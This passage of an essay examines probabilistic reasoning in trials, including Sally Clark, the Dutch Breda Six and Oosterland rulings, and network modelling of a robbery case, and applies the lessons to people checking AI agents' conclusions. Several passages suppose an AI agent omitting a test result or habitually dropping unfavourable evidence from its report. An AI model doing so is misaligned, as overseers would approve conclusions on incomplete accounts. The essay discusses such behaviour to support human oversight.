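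Sesardic also objects to Dawid's treatment of repeated deaths. Dawid had argued that anyone who squares the SIDS rate may as well square the murder rate, which makes two SIDS deaths about 116 times as likely as two murders. Sesardic points out that if the first death was an undetected murder, the killer still has care of the next baby. He takes his figure of a 10% chance of a second murder after a first from Helen Joyce's popular explanation of the case.

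The table shows how these choices change the result if the only possibilities are either two SIDS deaths or two murders. The last column uses Dawid's ratio of five for the medical evidence.

| Recorded SIDS deaths that were really murders | Chance of a second murder after a first | Second SIDS death after a first | Murder, before medical evidence | Murder, after medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
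| None | 0.78% | Four times as likely | 13% | 43% |
| None | 0.78% | No more likely | 38% | 75% |
| None | 10% | Four times as likely | 66% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.78% | Four times as likely | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | Four times as likely | 87% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | No more likely | 96% | 99% |

The first row uses Hill's murder estimates and the last is Sesardic's main calculation. Dawid's own figures give 4% after the medical evidence. Sesardic stresses that he isn't arguing Clark was guilty, only that the statisticians' premises don't support their conclusions.

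He is right that murder is more likely to recur than Dawid assumed, and probably right that the Society overstated the effect of dependence. Earlier studies had found that one SIDS death multiplied the risk of another by between 1.7 and 10.1. Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* reports that Bacon and colleagues reviewed these studies and concluded that most of the figures were too high. They thought the risk might be slightly raised. But Meadow gave the jury no reason to assume independence, and the study he cited warned that its figures left out other family factors.

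The 99% figure is much less secure. It depends heavily on the 10% chance of a second murder, which Joyce herself called almost certainly too high. Sesardic admits that nobody can collect data on what happens after undiscovered murders. His calculation also implies that 96% of families with two apparent SIDS deaths have had two murders. Carpenter and colleagues studied such families through a support programme for bereaved parents and concluded that second and third deaths are mostly natural, according to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. Sesardic replies that some families had opted out and that the team had counted suspicious cases as SIDS. The team thought it had probably included most of the families concerned. His second point is harder to answer, but a study of actual families is better evidence than a figure calculated by multiplying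 guesses.

Sesardic also shows that assuming innocence can be dangerous. In 1972 a leading journal published a paper that used the deaths of Waneta Hoyt's children to argue that a breathing disorder causes SIDS. More than twenty years later a court convicted her of killing all five children. Dawid (2008) wrote in *Statistics and the law* that influential views on both sides of the Clark case rested on dubious statistical arguments.

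### Explanations outside the comparison

All these calculations compare two SIDS deaths with two murders. Fenton has objected that this leaves out other possibilities, such as one murder and one natural death. The omission matters because the jury had to give a separate verdict for each baby. On Dawid's figures, with every death independent, two SIDS deaths are 116 times as likely as two murders but only about five times as likely as at least one murder. If the medical evidence is five times as likely given at least one murder as given two SIDS deaths, the probability of at least one murder is 49%, compared with 4% when two murders is the only alternative considered.

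A baby can also die of an identifiable disease, which is neither SIDS nor murder. The doctors at the trial largely agreed that Harry's death was not true SIDS, so the 1 in 73 million figure applied to an explanation that few of them accepted. They still had to decide whether he had died of something else.

After the first appeal, Clark's supporters found laboratory results from Harry's post-mortem in hospital records. The laboratory had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the normally sterile fluid around his brain and spine, which also contained cells that can indicate inflammation. Professor Morris, a pathologist, told the Court of Appeal that an overwhelming infection was the most likely cause of death. Dr Klein, an expert on childhood infections, disagreed because Harry had shown none of the signs Klein would expect. The judges found the two equally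 impressive and did not choose between them. They only had to decide whether the results might reasonably have changed the jury's decision, and they thought the results might have. Because the case about Christopher depended on the case about Harry, they quashed both convictions.

The judges allowed the appeal on another ground. They heard only brief argument about the statistics but thought that, after a full hearing, they would in all probability have allowed the appeal because of the statistics too.

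### What a chart or network could have caught

Nobody used a Wigmore chart or a Bayesian network at the trial, so what follows is a reconstruction. A key list for the step from Meadow's figure to guilt might look like this, with G again marking a generalization:

| No. | Proposition | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clark murdered both babies | 2 and 7G |
| 2 | The babies did not both die of SIDS | 3 and 6G |
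| 3 | The chance of two SIDS deaths in such a family is 1 in 73 million | 4 and 5G |
| 4 | The rate of SIDS in such families is 1 in 8,543 | The study |
| 5G | One SIDS death in a family does not make another more likely | Nothing at the trial |
| 6G | Something with so small a chance did not happen | Nothing at the trial |
| 7G | If two babies did not both die of SIDS, their mother murdered both | Nothing at the trial |

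5G is the independence assumption. 6G can't be right as it stands, because two babies in one family had died and every explanation for that is unlikely. 7G leaves out infection, other diseases, accidents, and the possibility of one murder and one natural death. The prosecution's case was mainly medical, but a lawyer with this list would have had good reason to question Meadow on all three points.

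A network would have made the comparison with murder harder to avoid. It needs a variable for each baby's cause of death, and the software can't calculate anything until somebody enters a probability for murder. The modeller also has to decide whether to draw an arrow between the two deaths. But a modeller who allowed only SIDS and murder as causes would have left out infection, as the statisticians did.

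Both tools could also have helped with the rest of the prosecution's case. The prosecution listed seven similarities between the deaths, among them that both babies were about the same age and that Clark was alone with each. A network requires an estimate of how likely each similarity would be if the deaths were natural. Babies of that age are especially vulnerable and spend most of their time with their mothers, so several of the likelihood ratios would have been close to 1. The judges in 2003 found that only two of the seven, signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, pointed to guilt.

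Those signs depended heavily on Williams, who reported the bruises, the torn skin inside Christopher's lip, and the bleeding around Harry's spine. A chart would show all these findings depending on his competence, much as the two monitoring reports in the outage case both depended on one sensor. The jury already had reason to doubt him. He had dropped his first diagnosis of Christopher without a convincing explanation, and the prosecution had accepted that the bleeding he reported inside Harry's eyes almost certainly came from an error in preparing the slides.

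Neither tool could have revealed the laboratory results. Williams knew about them but had left them out of his reports, and neither side's lawyers knew they existed. Someone charting the evidence carefully might have noticed the gap, because the experts had bacterial test results for Christopher but none for Harry. The proposition that Harry had no infection would have rested only on Williams's word. The jury noticed something similar without a chart and asked, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" Counsel and the doctors explained that there was no sample for chemical analysis. The prosecution recalled Williams to deal with the point, and he mentioned that some blood would have gone for viral studies. The judges found his answers factually accurate, but he did not mention the abnormal results. Someone checking an AI agent's work would be in the same position if the agent had left a test result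 out of everything it handed over.

### Bayes' rule in the jury room

English judges had already considered whether to teach juries the calculation that Clark's jury lacked. Only a DNA match linked Denis Adams to the rape he was tried for, and the prosecution's expert said such a match would occur by chance once in 200 million. But according to the Open University, Adams had an alibi, the victim did not pick him out of a line-up, and she had said her attacker was 20 to 25 years old, while Adams was 37.

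Adams's lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm the other evidence. *Probable cause?*, in Times Higher Education, recounts that they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how Bayes' rule combines different kinds of evidence. In *Appealing statistics*, Donnelly (2007) recalls trying to explain the rule to the judge and jury. At a later retrial, jurors received a questionnaire that took them through the calculation.

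Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror thinks 200,000 men could have committed the crime. The prior odds against Adams are then about 1 to 200,000, and the DNA match raises them to 1,000 to 1 in favour of guilt. If the juror thinks the alibi and the victim's evidence are together 20 times more likely if Adams is innocent, the odds fall to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. A second juror who chose 200 instead of 20 would reach 5 to 1, or 83%, so the two might disagree about whether to convict.

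The Court of Appeal allowed Adams's first appeal in 1996 but strongly disapproved of the method. In *Regina v Adams* the judges said it plunged the jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". They thought jurors should weigh evidence together, using common sense, not a formula. They also asked how twelve people who would choose different numbers could agree on one result. These remarks were not binding, because the appeal had not raised the issue and the prosecution had accepted the method. A second jury convicted Adams, and the court returned to the question in *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* in 1997. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, the court ruled that complex mathematical theorems have no place in a straightforward rape case because they confuse and distract the jury.

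Statisticians answer that the prosecution had already given the jury a number, "1 in 200 million", which jurors had to weigh against an alibi somehow. Common sense gives them little idea how much an alibi should count against such a figure. A calculation at least shows where jurors disagree, as it does for the two jurors above. Roberts and Aitken add that ordinary education doesn't prepare jurors for this kind of reasoning, and that lawyers may be little better at it.

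The judges' practical worry is still reasonable. Twelve jurors who have just learned Bayes' rule could easily make a mistake, or trust a result just because it came from a formula. Much of this objection doesn't apply to an engineer checking an AI agent's conclusion, because she can use software, take her time and try several sets of numbers, and she doesn't have to agree with eleven other people.

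The Court of Appeal set out a simpler approach in July 1996 in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different Adams. It explained the prosecutor's fallacy and said that the value of DNA evidence depends critically on what else is known about the suspect. Under its guidance, the jury hears roughly how many people would share the profile. If one man in a million has it, about 26 men in the United Kingdom might match, and the jury decides whether the other evidence shows that the defendant is the one who left the DNA. This follows the reasoning behind Bayes' rule but uses counts of people instead of the formula.

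Clark's lawyers argued at her first appeal that the prosecution had ignored this guidance, but the judges rejected that argument. A similar explanation would have suited her case. The jury could have heard roughly how many families lose two babies to natural causes, how many to murder, and how uncertain both numbers are.

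## Dutch rulings on Bayesian reports about whole cases

Dutch courts, where professional judges decide without a jury, also used a very small probability to help convict the nurse Lucia de Berk. She went to prison in 2004 for poisoning seven hospital patients. According to Darroch, in *Dutch justice*, the case against her relied on how unlikely it was that so many patients would die naturally in her care. Prakken and Meester think the judges probably concluded that the deaths could not be a coincidence because such a coincidence was so unlikely. As in Clark's case, they needed to ask how rare the alternative was, and nurses who murder their patients are very rare. The judges then treated one murder as proven and used it to help prove the others. Prakken (2020), in *Rechters en Raadsheren over Bayes*, points out that by the same reasoning, evidence that one patient died naturally should have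 weakened the other charges. Each side had nominated a statistician, and the Dutch statistics magazine STAtOR (2004) invited both to write about the case. Its editors traced the statisticians' disagreement to different views of their role in court. Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, played an important part in exposing the mistake. A new examination found that natural causes could explain all the deaths, and a court quashed the conviction in 2010.

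This and other miscarriages of justice made Dutch lawyers more interested in what scientists said about evidence. Some scientists then went beyond correcting mistakes and calculated the probability of guilt for entire cases. Mackor believes the Netherlands is the only country whose courts have ruled on such calculations.

### The Breda Six

In 1993 somebody killed a 56-year-old woman in her son's restaurant in Breda after closing time. Courts convicted three young men and three young women, mainly because the women had confessed. The men always said they were innocent, and one of the women withdrew her confession during the first appeal. Darroch reports that the women contradicted one another and described banknotes stolen from gambling machines that took only coins. According to ACAS, the Dutch advisory committee on closed criminal cases, there were new forensic tests in 2009, and in June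 2012 an advocate-general asked for a review of all six convictions. The Supreme Court reopened the case that year, and the Court of Appeal in The Hague retried all six.

In March 2015 the prosecution submitted an 80-page report by Frans Alkemade, the climate physicist who later analysed the Oosterland fires. He estimated the prior odds, gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, and multiplied everything together. He put the probability that at least one of the six was involved in the crime at 99.7%.

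A court can do little with that conclusion, because it has to decide about each defendant separately. If exactly one of the six was involved and the evidence pointed equally to all of them, each would have only about a 17% probability of guilt, and Alkemade's figure would still be correct. The 99.7% figure does not show how the real evidence distinguished between the defendants.

The court appointed Prakken to assess the report. Prakken (2018) describes the dispute in *A new use case for argumentation support tools* and acknowledges that his own part in it may have coloured his account. One of his criticisms concerned a snack bar next door to the restaurant. Two of the women worked there, and they knew three other suspects whom an anonymous police informant had linked to the crime. Alkemade estimated the chance of this coincidence at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 if all six were innocent,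 and gave it a likelihood ratio of between 500 and 1,000. That ratio is right only if the coincidence was certain to occur given that some of them were guilty. Alkemade defended this by comparing it to the case of a burglar who gets into a house with its key. If the suspect is the burglar, he must have had the key. But in Alkemade's account of the crime, one or more of the women lured the victim to the restaurant, and Prakken replied that someone who didn't work next door could have done that too.

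If the coincidence had a 10% probability given guilt, its likelihood ratio would be ten times lower, between 50 and 100. A probability of 99.7% corresponds to odds of about 332 to 1. If two of Alkemade's likelihood ratios were ten times too high, the correct odds would be about 3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. Multiplying many estimates can therefore produce a figure close to certainty that depends mostly on a couple of debatable judgements.

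Prakken's main objection was that Alkemade was not an expert on the evidence. Alkemade had estimated probabilities for rigor mortis, blood, hair, DNA, hearsay, and the reliability of confessions. For the confessions, he used criminological figures on how often members of different ethnic groups confess. The prosecution answered that he taught Bayesian reasoning to judges and prosecutors. Teaching it shows that he understood the calculations, but not that he could estimate the probabilities for these kinds of evidence.

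In its verdict of 14 October 2015, the court accepted Alkemade as an expert, citing his doctorate in physics, his experience with Bayesian analysis in other fields, and his teaching. It reasoned that if judges tested experts in a new field too strictly, nobody would ever qualify and courts could not use new science. But it disregarded his conclusions because it found too little scientific consensus that the method works reliably in complex cases, where many findings depend on one another. Experts also disagreed about which findings to include, how to estimate the probabilities, and what expertise this required.

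Prakken finds it odd that the court accepted Alkemade as an expert but rejected his method. He also noticed that the judges disregarded Alkemade's "conclusions", not his report, and suspects they wanted to be free to use parts of it. The court convicted all six again, mainly because it thought new evidence had confirmed that the confessions were reliable. The judges therefore agreed with Alkemade that some of the six were involved, but this doesn't support his method, because nobody knows independently whether the verdict was right. The defence lawyers said they would go to the Supreme Court, according to NL Times' *Breda Six convicted again in 1993 restaurant owner killing* (2015).

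### The rulings that followed

| Date | Court | What the court had before it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Court of Appeal, The Hague | Alkemade, for the prosecution: 99.7% that at least one of six defendants was involved | Disregarded his conclusions |
| May 2016 | District Court, Zeeland-West-Brabant | Derksen, for the defence: the defendant is probably innocent | Disregarded his reports |
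| November 2016 | Court of Appeal, 's-Hertogenbosch | Alkemade, for the prosecution: at least 99.8% that the defendant was involved in several fires | Did not use his report |
| May 2017 | Court of Appeal, 's-Hertogenbosch | A request from the prosecution to appoint Alkemade | Refused |
| February 2018 | Court of Appeal, 's-Hertogenbosch | Derksen, for the defence: 98.3% that the defendant is innocent | Disregarded his reports |
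| November 2020 | Court of Appeal, 's-Hertogenbosch | A forensic institute's report on traces only | Accepted the method |

Derksen, who had helped to clear de Berk, wrote a Bayesian report for the defence in a case about a killing, where DNA had been found on the victim's neck. The district court in Zeeland-West-Brabant objected that his result depended heavily on how he had selected and weighed the evidence, and said it had done both differently. It did not rule out that Bayes' rule could help to find the truth if applied correctly, but held that the final question of guilt does not lend itself to probability theory and is for the judge to decide.

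The 's-Hertogenbosch court went into more detail in the appeal. It called Derksen's selection of facts arbitrary and found many of his assumptions wrong or impossible to follow. It also criticized the method, saying that Bayesian analysis assumes that all pieces of evidence are independent given the hypotheses, that numbers create an appearance of objectivity, and that nobody can test a subjective prior objectively. It also questioned whether degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability.

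Prakken thinks the last point would rule out too much. If philosophical disagreement were enough to keep a way of reasoning out of court, judges could not use arguments or stories either, because no theory of legal proof is generally accepted. The same court also relied on a DNA report whose significance depends on Bayes' rule. The expert had written that cell material from the victim's neck could have come from the victim and the defendant, and that the chance of a random person's DNA matching was less than one in a billion. The judges restated this as "the fact" that the defendant's DNA was there. Strictly speaking, this is the prosecutor's fallacy, because they did not mention the prior probability that the DNA was his.

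The mistake probably made little difference here. Even if any of some 17 million people in the Netherlands could have left the DNA and nothing else pointed to the defendant, the match would raise the odds that it was his to at least 59 to 1, or a probability of 98%, leaving aside relatives and laboratory errors. Other evidence against him would raise the odds further. But if the match probability were one in a million, the same assumptions would give only about a 6% probability that the DNA was his, so judges who write this way will sometimes be badly wrong.

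Alkemade's second report concerned the small fires in Oosterland. The first court had acquitted the defendant in 2014 because it considered the two main statements against him unreliable. For the appeal, Alkemade put the chance of fifteen unrelated arson cases in such a town within six months at no more than one in a million. He inferred that the fires must have been related and set by one or more serial arsonists. Prakken, whom the court had again appointed, recognized this inference as the prosecutor's fallacy.

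Related fires may still have been the best explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serial arsonist becomes active in such a town in one half-year out of 10,000, and has a 10% chance of setting that many fires. The probability of an arsonist and fifteen fires is 1 in 100,000, ten times the probability of fifteen unrelated fires, so the fires are probably related. If serial arsonists were a hundred times rarer, the fires would probably be unrelated. Alkemade drew his conclusion before making any such comparison, and Prakken and Meester suspect this conclusion may have influenced the estimates he made later in the report.

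In reply to Prakken's criticism, Alkemade admitted that he had no expertise in any of the types of evidence in the case. He said his report was useful because it showed the judges which questions they had to answer. They could treat it as a spreadsheet, fill in their own probabilities, and multiply them. Prakken answered that finding the right questions also takes expertise, and that no doctor would ask a climate physicist which tests to run on a seriously ill patient. Prakken is right about technical evidence, but an outsider with a good checklist can still ask a useful question that specialists have overlooked. The bigger weakness of Alkemade's approach is that a spreadsheet with one row for each piece of evidence has no place to ask whether two pieces depend on each other.

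The 's-Hertogenbosch court said only that it had not used the report in view of Prakken's objections. It convicted the defendant of seven fires and acquitted him of nine. Alkemade's figure could not have led to that verdict, because a 99.8% probability that someone was involved in several fires doesn't indicate which ones.

In May 2017 the same court refused the prosecution's request to appoint Alkemade in another case. It called Bayesian analysis of complex criminal cases controversial and its reliability uncertain. But it added that no law prevents the prosecution from submitting such a report, and repeated this in October 2018. Parties in Dutch cases may therefore submit a whole-case analysis, although none of the courts above relied on one.

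### A single trace or a whole case

These rulings encouraged defence lawyers to attack ordinary forensic reports that used likelihood ratios. In a 2016 Gelderland case, the defence cited the Breda Six case against a report on a DNA match. The experts explained that the comparison was wrong because they had evaluated only the DNA. In November 2020 the 's-Hertogenbosch court itself made the same distinction. It said there was consensus on using the Bayesian method to weigh forensic evidence alone, and that the defence's objection apparently concerned the analysis of an entire case.

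Mackor divides the uses further. By a whole-case analysis she doesn't mean one that covers every document in the file, but one that relates at least the hypotheses of guilt and innocence to the most important evidence. Dutch courts have treated the uses she distinguishes as follows:

| Use of the Bayesian method | Position in Dutch rulings |
|---|---|
| A forensic expert weighs a single trace | Accepted |
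| Another expert, such as a psychologist, weighs a single item | Unclear |
| An outside expert analyses the whole case | Courts have disregarded the result |
| Judges analyse the whole case themselves, perhaps with an adviser | No clear ruling |

The Supreme Court has not settled these questions. In 2020 it dismissed a complaint about a psychologist's use of the method, and in 2021 one about its use in a case that involved only forensic traces. Both times it used a provision that allows it to reject an appeal without answering the legal questions. In the first case the advocate-general had advised that the reliability of a method is a question of fact, which the Supreme Court does not review. Mackor objects that whether a method suits a type of evidence at all is a more general question, on which lower courts need guidance. She searched published criminal rulings up to 1 October 2025 and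 found no Supreme Court decision giving such guidance.

Likelihood ratios for single traces are accepted, but judges can still find them hard to use. Prakken and Mackor discuss a Netherlands Forensic Institute report from a recent case of alleged insurance fraud, which involved many collisions with the same suspects. They identify three problems that made the report especially hard for judges to interpret.

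### Did the courts reject the right thing?

Mackor agrees with the results of the rulings on whole-case reports but criticizes the courts' reasoning. In her view, they confused the method with its application. Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability, and forensic scientists don't dispute it, but the inputs an analyst gives it are open to doubt.

The clearest example is the 's-Hertogenbosch court's statement that the method assumes independence. The general rule for multiplying probabilities allows for dependence, and only a simplified version, which critics call naive Bayes, assumes independence. The friendship between the two suspected arsonists shows how much dependence can matter. Alkemade supposed that 200 of Oosterland's 2,400 inhabitants could have been the defendant's best friend, which gave a probability of 1 in 200 that the two were best friends if both were innocent.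 But both men were outsiders in the town and had similar ways of life. If two such men had a 1 in 20 chance of being best friends, the likelihood ratio could be at most 20, a tenth of the figure Alkemade used.

Mackor's criticism is mathematically correct but a little hard on the judges. Derksen had used the naive version, so the 's-Hertogenbosch court described his calculation accurately. Its only mistake was to attribute the calculation's weakness to Bayesian analysis in general. The Hague court also had good reasons for its doubts. It pointed out that experts disagreed about how to select findings and estimate probabilities, which is where Mackor locates the problem. Prakken had told the court that a method is reliable if different analysts who apply it to the same case reach similar results. By that definition, a procedure that leaves the most important choices to each analyst is unreliable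 even if its formula is correct.

He suggests that the court could have gone further and said that no advance in Bayesian theory will ever be enough to establish the truth in a criminal case, because the theory doesn't supply the inputs. The same is true of charts. Dutch courts have not ruled on an expert's chart of a whole case, apparently because nobody has offered them one, but judges would have the same reason to ask who had chosen its propositions.

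### The judge's seat

Mackor has her own reason for agreeing with the courts: she worries that an outside expert would take over the judges' role, which is also the worry behind her double-check proposal. Under Dutch law, judges must select and weigh the evidence themselves, and they may convict only if the lawful evidence at the trial convinces them. They could reject an expert's final figure, but they would still be relying on the expert's selection of evidence. Stevens and Meester agree that the Zeeland-West-Brabant court was right to feel that the expert was taking over the judge's role.

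Prakken adds that many of Derksen's estimates, such as how far to trust a defendant's statement, were matters of common sense, which Dutch law leaves to the judge. Experts may report only on their own field, so these estimates had no proper place in the trial, however sensible they were.

The argument about the judge's seat has the advantage of not depending on the state of the science. It would apply even to an expert who knew everything about every kind of evidence, because the law makes the judges responsible for the decision. But it doesn't separate whole-case reports from other reports as neatly as Mackor suggests. A report on whether the suspect's shoe or a similar one made a print also leaves something out, because somebody else may have been wearing the suspect's shoe. Judges can notice one such omission and deal with it themselves, whereas a whole-case analysis may contain dozens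 that affect one another.

The argument is also much weaker when the judges do the modelling. Mackor therefore asks who makes a whole-case analysis, at what stage, and for what purpose. The Dutch rulings concern experts' reports that one side submits as part of the proceedings. A court could consistently reject such reports and still allow the double-check proposal, in which judges test their own thinking in chambers. If judges used a network to justify their verdict in the published judgment, there would be a different worry, that readers might mistake rough estimates for measurements.

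### Who chooses what goes on an AI agent's chart

An AI agent that charts its own reasoning is in much the same position as Alkemade or Derksen, and the person who has to approve its conclusion is in the judges' position. If the agent chooses the hypotheses and the evidence, the most important mistake may be in those choices, and the overseer could miss it even after checking every arrow in the chart.

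The hypotheses are the easiest part of the analysis for the overseer to control. Suppose the engineer's company made six changes on the day of the outage, and the agent reports a 99.7% probability that at least one of them contributed. This may be true, but she can't tell from it which change to reverse. She knows what she has to decide, so she should write the ultimate probandum herself, which takes a few minutes even if the run lasted for days.

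The choice of evidence is harder to check. The judges in Zeeland-West-Brabant could see that Derksen's selection differed from theirs because they had studied the case themselves. An engineer who has seen only the agent's chart has no selection of her own to compare it with, and she can't read hundreds of tool results to make one. She could instead ask for a list of everything the agent left out and check a random sample. If she reads 30 omitted records and none belongs on the chart, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the omitted records do. She would catch an agent that habitually drops unfavourable results this way, but she would probably miss a single decisive record among 500.

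The engineer could also appoint a critic, as the Dutch courts did. Prakken wrote about 40 pages on each of Alkemade's reports in the Breda and Oosterland cases, so the judges did not have to find the weaknesses alone. A second AI agent could criticize a chart in the same way, provided that it can search the original records and not just the first agent's selection. The engineer would still have to check its objections. In the Breda case, Prakken claimed that one of Alkemade's probabilities did not follow from his assumptions, but conceded after some discussion that it did.

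For a company, unlike a court, who selects the evidence is mostly a practical question. If agents selected evidence as well as careful people do, an engineer would lose little by letting them do so for a routine fault. But their skill wouldn't settle the question when an agent's conclusion could lead to someone losing a job or being denied medical treatment, because that person may reasonably want a human to choose the evidence and be able to explain the choice.

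## Whether two analysts draw the same network, and how long it takes

A company that doesn't want to rely on an agent's own chart can ask an engineer to draw one. This helps only if the result depends mainly on the evidence and not on who draws the chart, which was Prakken's test of a reliable method in the Breda case. If analysts reach different results from the same file, a judge learns little when a verdict matches one analyst's network, because another analyst might have drawn a network that contradicts it. The same is true of an engineer who approves an agent's conclusion because it agrees with her chart.

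### Two networks from one verdict

In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen (2025) each modelled the same Dutch robbery case without seeing the other's work. An armed man robbed a supermarket in Nieuw-Dordrecht in March 2021. An appeal court convicted the defendant on many fairly weak items of evidence, including camera footage of a car, witnesses' descriptions, the robber's gait, a gun the defendant owned and the location of his phone. An outside expert chose the case and translated the verdict, so neither modeller knew the case beforehand. Both used only the evidence mentioned in the verdict.

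One modeller built the network from idioms, the standard patterns that Fenton's group uses. The other started with the story of the robbery in time order, then added variables connecting the robber to the defendant.

| | Idiom modeller | Scenario modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the verdict | 82 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Drawing the network | 54 minutes | 3 hours |
| Adding the numbers | 52 minutes | 4 hours |
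| Total time | 188 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| Variables before and after adding numbers | 23 and 24 | 52 and 52 |
| Arrows before and after adding numbers | 29 and 25 | 57 and 56 |

The networks differ in size partly because the idiom modeller used free software that allows only 50 states in total, enough for 25 yes-or-no variables, and had to leave out details about the reliability of the evidence. The two modellers also used different methods and spent different amounts of time, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the networks comes from the modellers seeing the case differently. But both worked from a verdict in which judges had already selected the evidence. Two analysts with a full police file, or with the record of an agent's 554 tool calls, would have much more to disagree about.

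The study compares the networks' structures and leaves the probabilities for later publications, so it doesn't show whether both networks supported the same verdict. Each modeller thought their network followed the court's logic, but neither thought it was complete.

Drawing the networks revealed gaps in the court's account. Both modellers wanted to know how common the defendant's type of car was, and the idiom modeller asked the same about the gun. The scenario modeller noticed that the court had assumed, without giving a reason, that the man running to and from the car was the man in the shop. The phone signal near the supermarket might also have meant only that the defendant was at home. The idiom modeller, by contrast, saw no alternative explanation that the court had missed.

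The idiom modeller reported no probabilistic fallacy, and the scenario modeller could not tell without numbers whether there was one. The court may not have committed one, in which case the study can't show whether a network would catch one. The results on gaps are more encouraging. Two engineers who chart an agent's conclusion separately could combine their lists of questions even if their charts look quite different.

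### How adding numbers changed the networks

Mackor suggests that judges could draw a network and stop before adding numbers. Hampson and van Leeuwen tested what judges would miss by stopping there. They finished the drawing first and filled in the probability tables afterwards. While working on the table for whether the robber had used the defendant's gun, the idiom modeller realized that the network needed a separate variable for whether the robber's gun was gold. The defendant's gun was gold, but witnesses had described a silver one. The same modeller deleted an arrow between two eyewitnesses' descriptions. In the scenario network, only 34 of the 52 variables stayed the same, and its modeller renamed, redefined or replaced the rest.

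Both modellers said they made these changes because of the numbers, not the extra time. They may be right, but nobody spent the same number of hours rereading a diagram without numbers, so the study can't show which was responsible. If they are right, someone drawing a Wigmore chart misses a useful prompt, because the method doesn't require them to consider how probable the evidence would be if the conclusion were false.

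The modellers changed about a quarter of their variable names while adding numbers, and when they compared networks they repeatedly had to ask each other what a variable meant. One label, "CCTV footage", could refer to several things. A Wigmore chart leaves less room for this confusion because every entry on its key list has to be a full proposition, such as "The sensor registered the first failed checkout at 14:05".

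### Whether a shared method is enough

The best evidence that modellers can agree comes from the Simonshaven case, where the four members of Fenton's group drafted separate networks that differed mainly in their level of detail. Fenton and colleagues credit the idioms they all used, and conclude that this approach can overcome the complaint that every modeller produces a different network. But they call the drafts "reasonably consistent" without giving a measure of agreement, and three of the four had developed the idioms. Their experience suggests that close colleagues with a common method can draw similar networks, but it doesn't show that strangers would. People who share a method may also share its omissions.

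Van Leeuwen and Verheij (2019), in *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Methods for Analyzing Evidential Reasoning*, point out that separate authors who analysed the Simonshaven case with different methods made "rather different selections" of what to model. To compare methods more fairly, they built two models of another murder themselves, a Bayesian network and a ranking of possible cases without numbers. The two models responded to the evidence in much the same way, but the ranking had influenced the numbers they chose for the network, so this agreement is weak evidence that either model is right.

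Another option is to accept that networks will differ and weigh them against each other. Neil and colleagues give each network a weight proportional to

prior weight × probability of the known facts according to that network.

In their invented murder case, a judge starts with a weight of 0.8 for the prosecution's network and 0.2 for the defence's. The known facts have a probability of 0.33 under the prosecution's account and 0.05 under the defence's. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.264 and 0.010, so the prosecution's network gets 96% of the weight. Because that network makes guilt almost certain and the defence's makes it almost impossible, the weighted average probability of guilt is also about 96%. Cross-examination then reveals that the defendant often visited the scene, which explains his DNA, and that a camera filmed someone like him at a cinema at the time.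 This footage would be very unlikely if the prosecution's account were true, and the average falls to 0.03%.

This method gives more weight to a network that fits facts that emerge after its maker built it, which is a better test than agreement with a verdict. The judge still has to choose the prior weights and decide how surprising each new fact is. Neil and colleagues also warn that the average could be badly misleading if neither network contains the truth.

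### Testing the network as a whole

After comparing their networks, the two robbery modellers built a joint one. Van Leeuwen and Hampson (2026) put it through three tests in *Casing the Joint*. The joint network has 51 variables and 67 arrows. The prior probability of guilt is 0.0001, based on a rough estimate of how many men in the area owned guns. With all the evidence entered, the probability rises to 0.998, so the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by about five million.

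For the first test, they used the network to calculate a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence separately. The gun evidence had a combined ratio of 1, so it made no difference, and neither did two of the three items about a tattoo. The third was a witness's statement that the robber had a tattoo on his neck. The defendant had no neck tattoo, so the statement would clear him if true, yet its ratio was 0.96, which hardly helps the defence.

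The largest ratio, 141, was for a late identification. A witness in the shop had at first recognized only the robber's accent. After hearing who the defendant was, she said the robber was her former partner. The modellers thought such a memory should count for much less.

The second test was to enter the evidence in roughly the order in which it emerged:

| Evidence entered so far | Probability of guilt |
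|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| Early witness evidence | Under 1% |
| The robber's gait | 32% |
| The prosecution's other evidence, except the late identification | 94% |
| The defence's evidence | 78% |
| The late identification | 99.8% |

The witness's change of mind therefore takes the case from serious doubt to near certainty. If her identification had a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 141, the final probability would be about 95%.

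This test also shows how much the items overlap. The make of the car raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. Two more items about the car had ratios of 12 and 14 on their own, but together they raised the probability only to 89%. Multiplying all the separate ratios, as if the items were independent, would give about 145 billion, nearly 30,000 times the combined ratio in the network.

For the third test, the modellers left out the gun and calculated the probability of guilt for all 65,536 combinations of the other 16 items, each of which could favour either side. With fewer than six items favouring the prosecution, the probability was always close to zero. But they found two sets of six that kept it at 50% or more whatever the other ten items showed. Both sets included the gait, the general description, the phone signal near the scene and the late identification. The model would still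 have given a probability of guilt of at least 50% even if the car had not matched and a witness had seen a tattoo, with nothing to contradict her. The modellers considered this wrong, and only this test revealed it.

They had agreed on the numbers in every table, although they had doubts about how to model the gun. An input can look reasonable even when its effect on the whole network is hard to foresee. Suppose an observation reaches an agent's final answer through five summaries, each with an 80% chance of preserving what the previous one said and a 20% chance of reversing it. An engineer might accept 80% as fairly reliable at each step, but checking the five tables one by one would not reveal that the final version has only a 54% chance of matching the original and, as evidence about the original, a likelihood ratio of just 1.17.

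These tests need numbers, so nobody can run them on a Wigmore chart. They also can't settle whether the network or the modeller is mistaken. Whenever the two disagreed, van Leeuwen and Hampson assumed that the network was wrong, though they acknowledge that people's intuitions about combined evidence are often poor. This assumption is dangerous when the network is used to double-check a verdict, because a judge who adjusts the tables until the result feels right is no longer testing it. It would be safer to trace each surprise back to a particular table or arrow, and change that table or arrow only for a reason that doesn't depend on the final result. The late identification meets this standard, because the witness named the defendant only after learning who he was.

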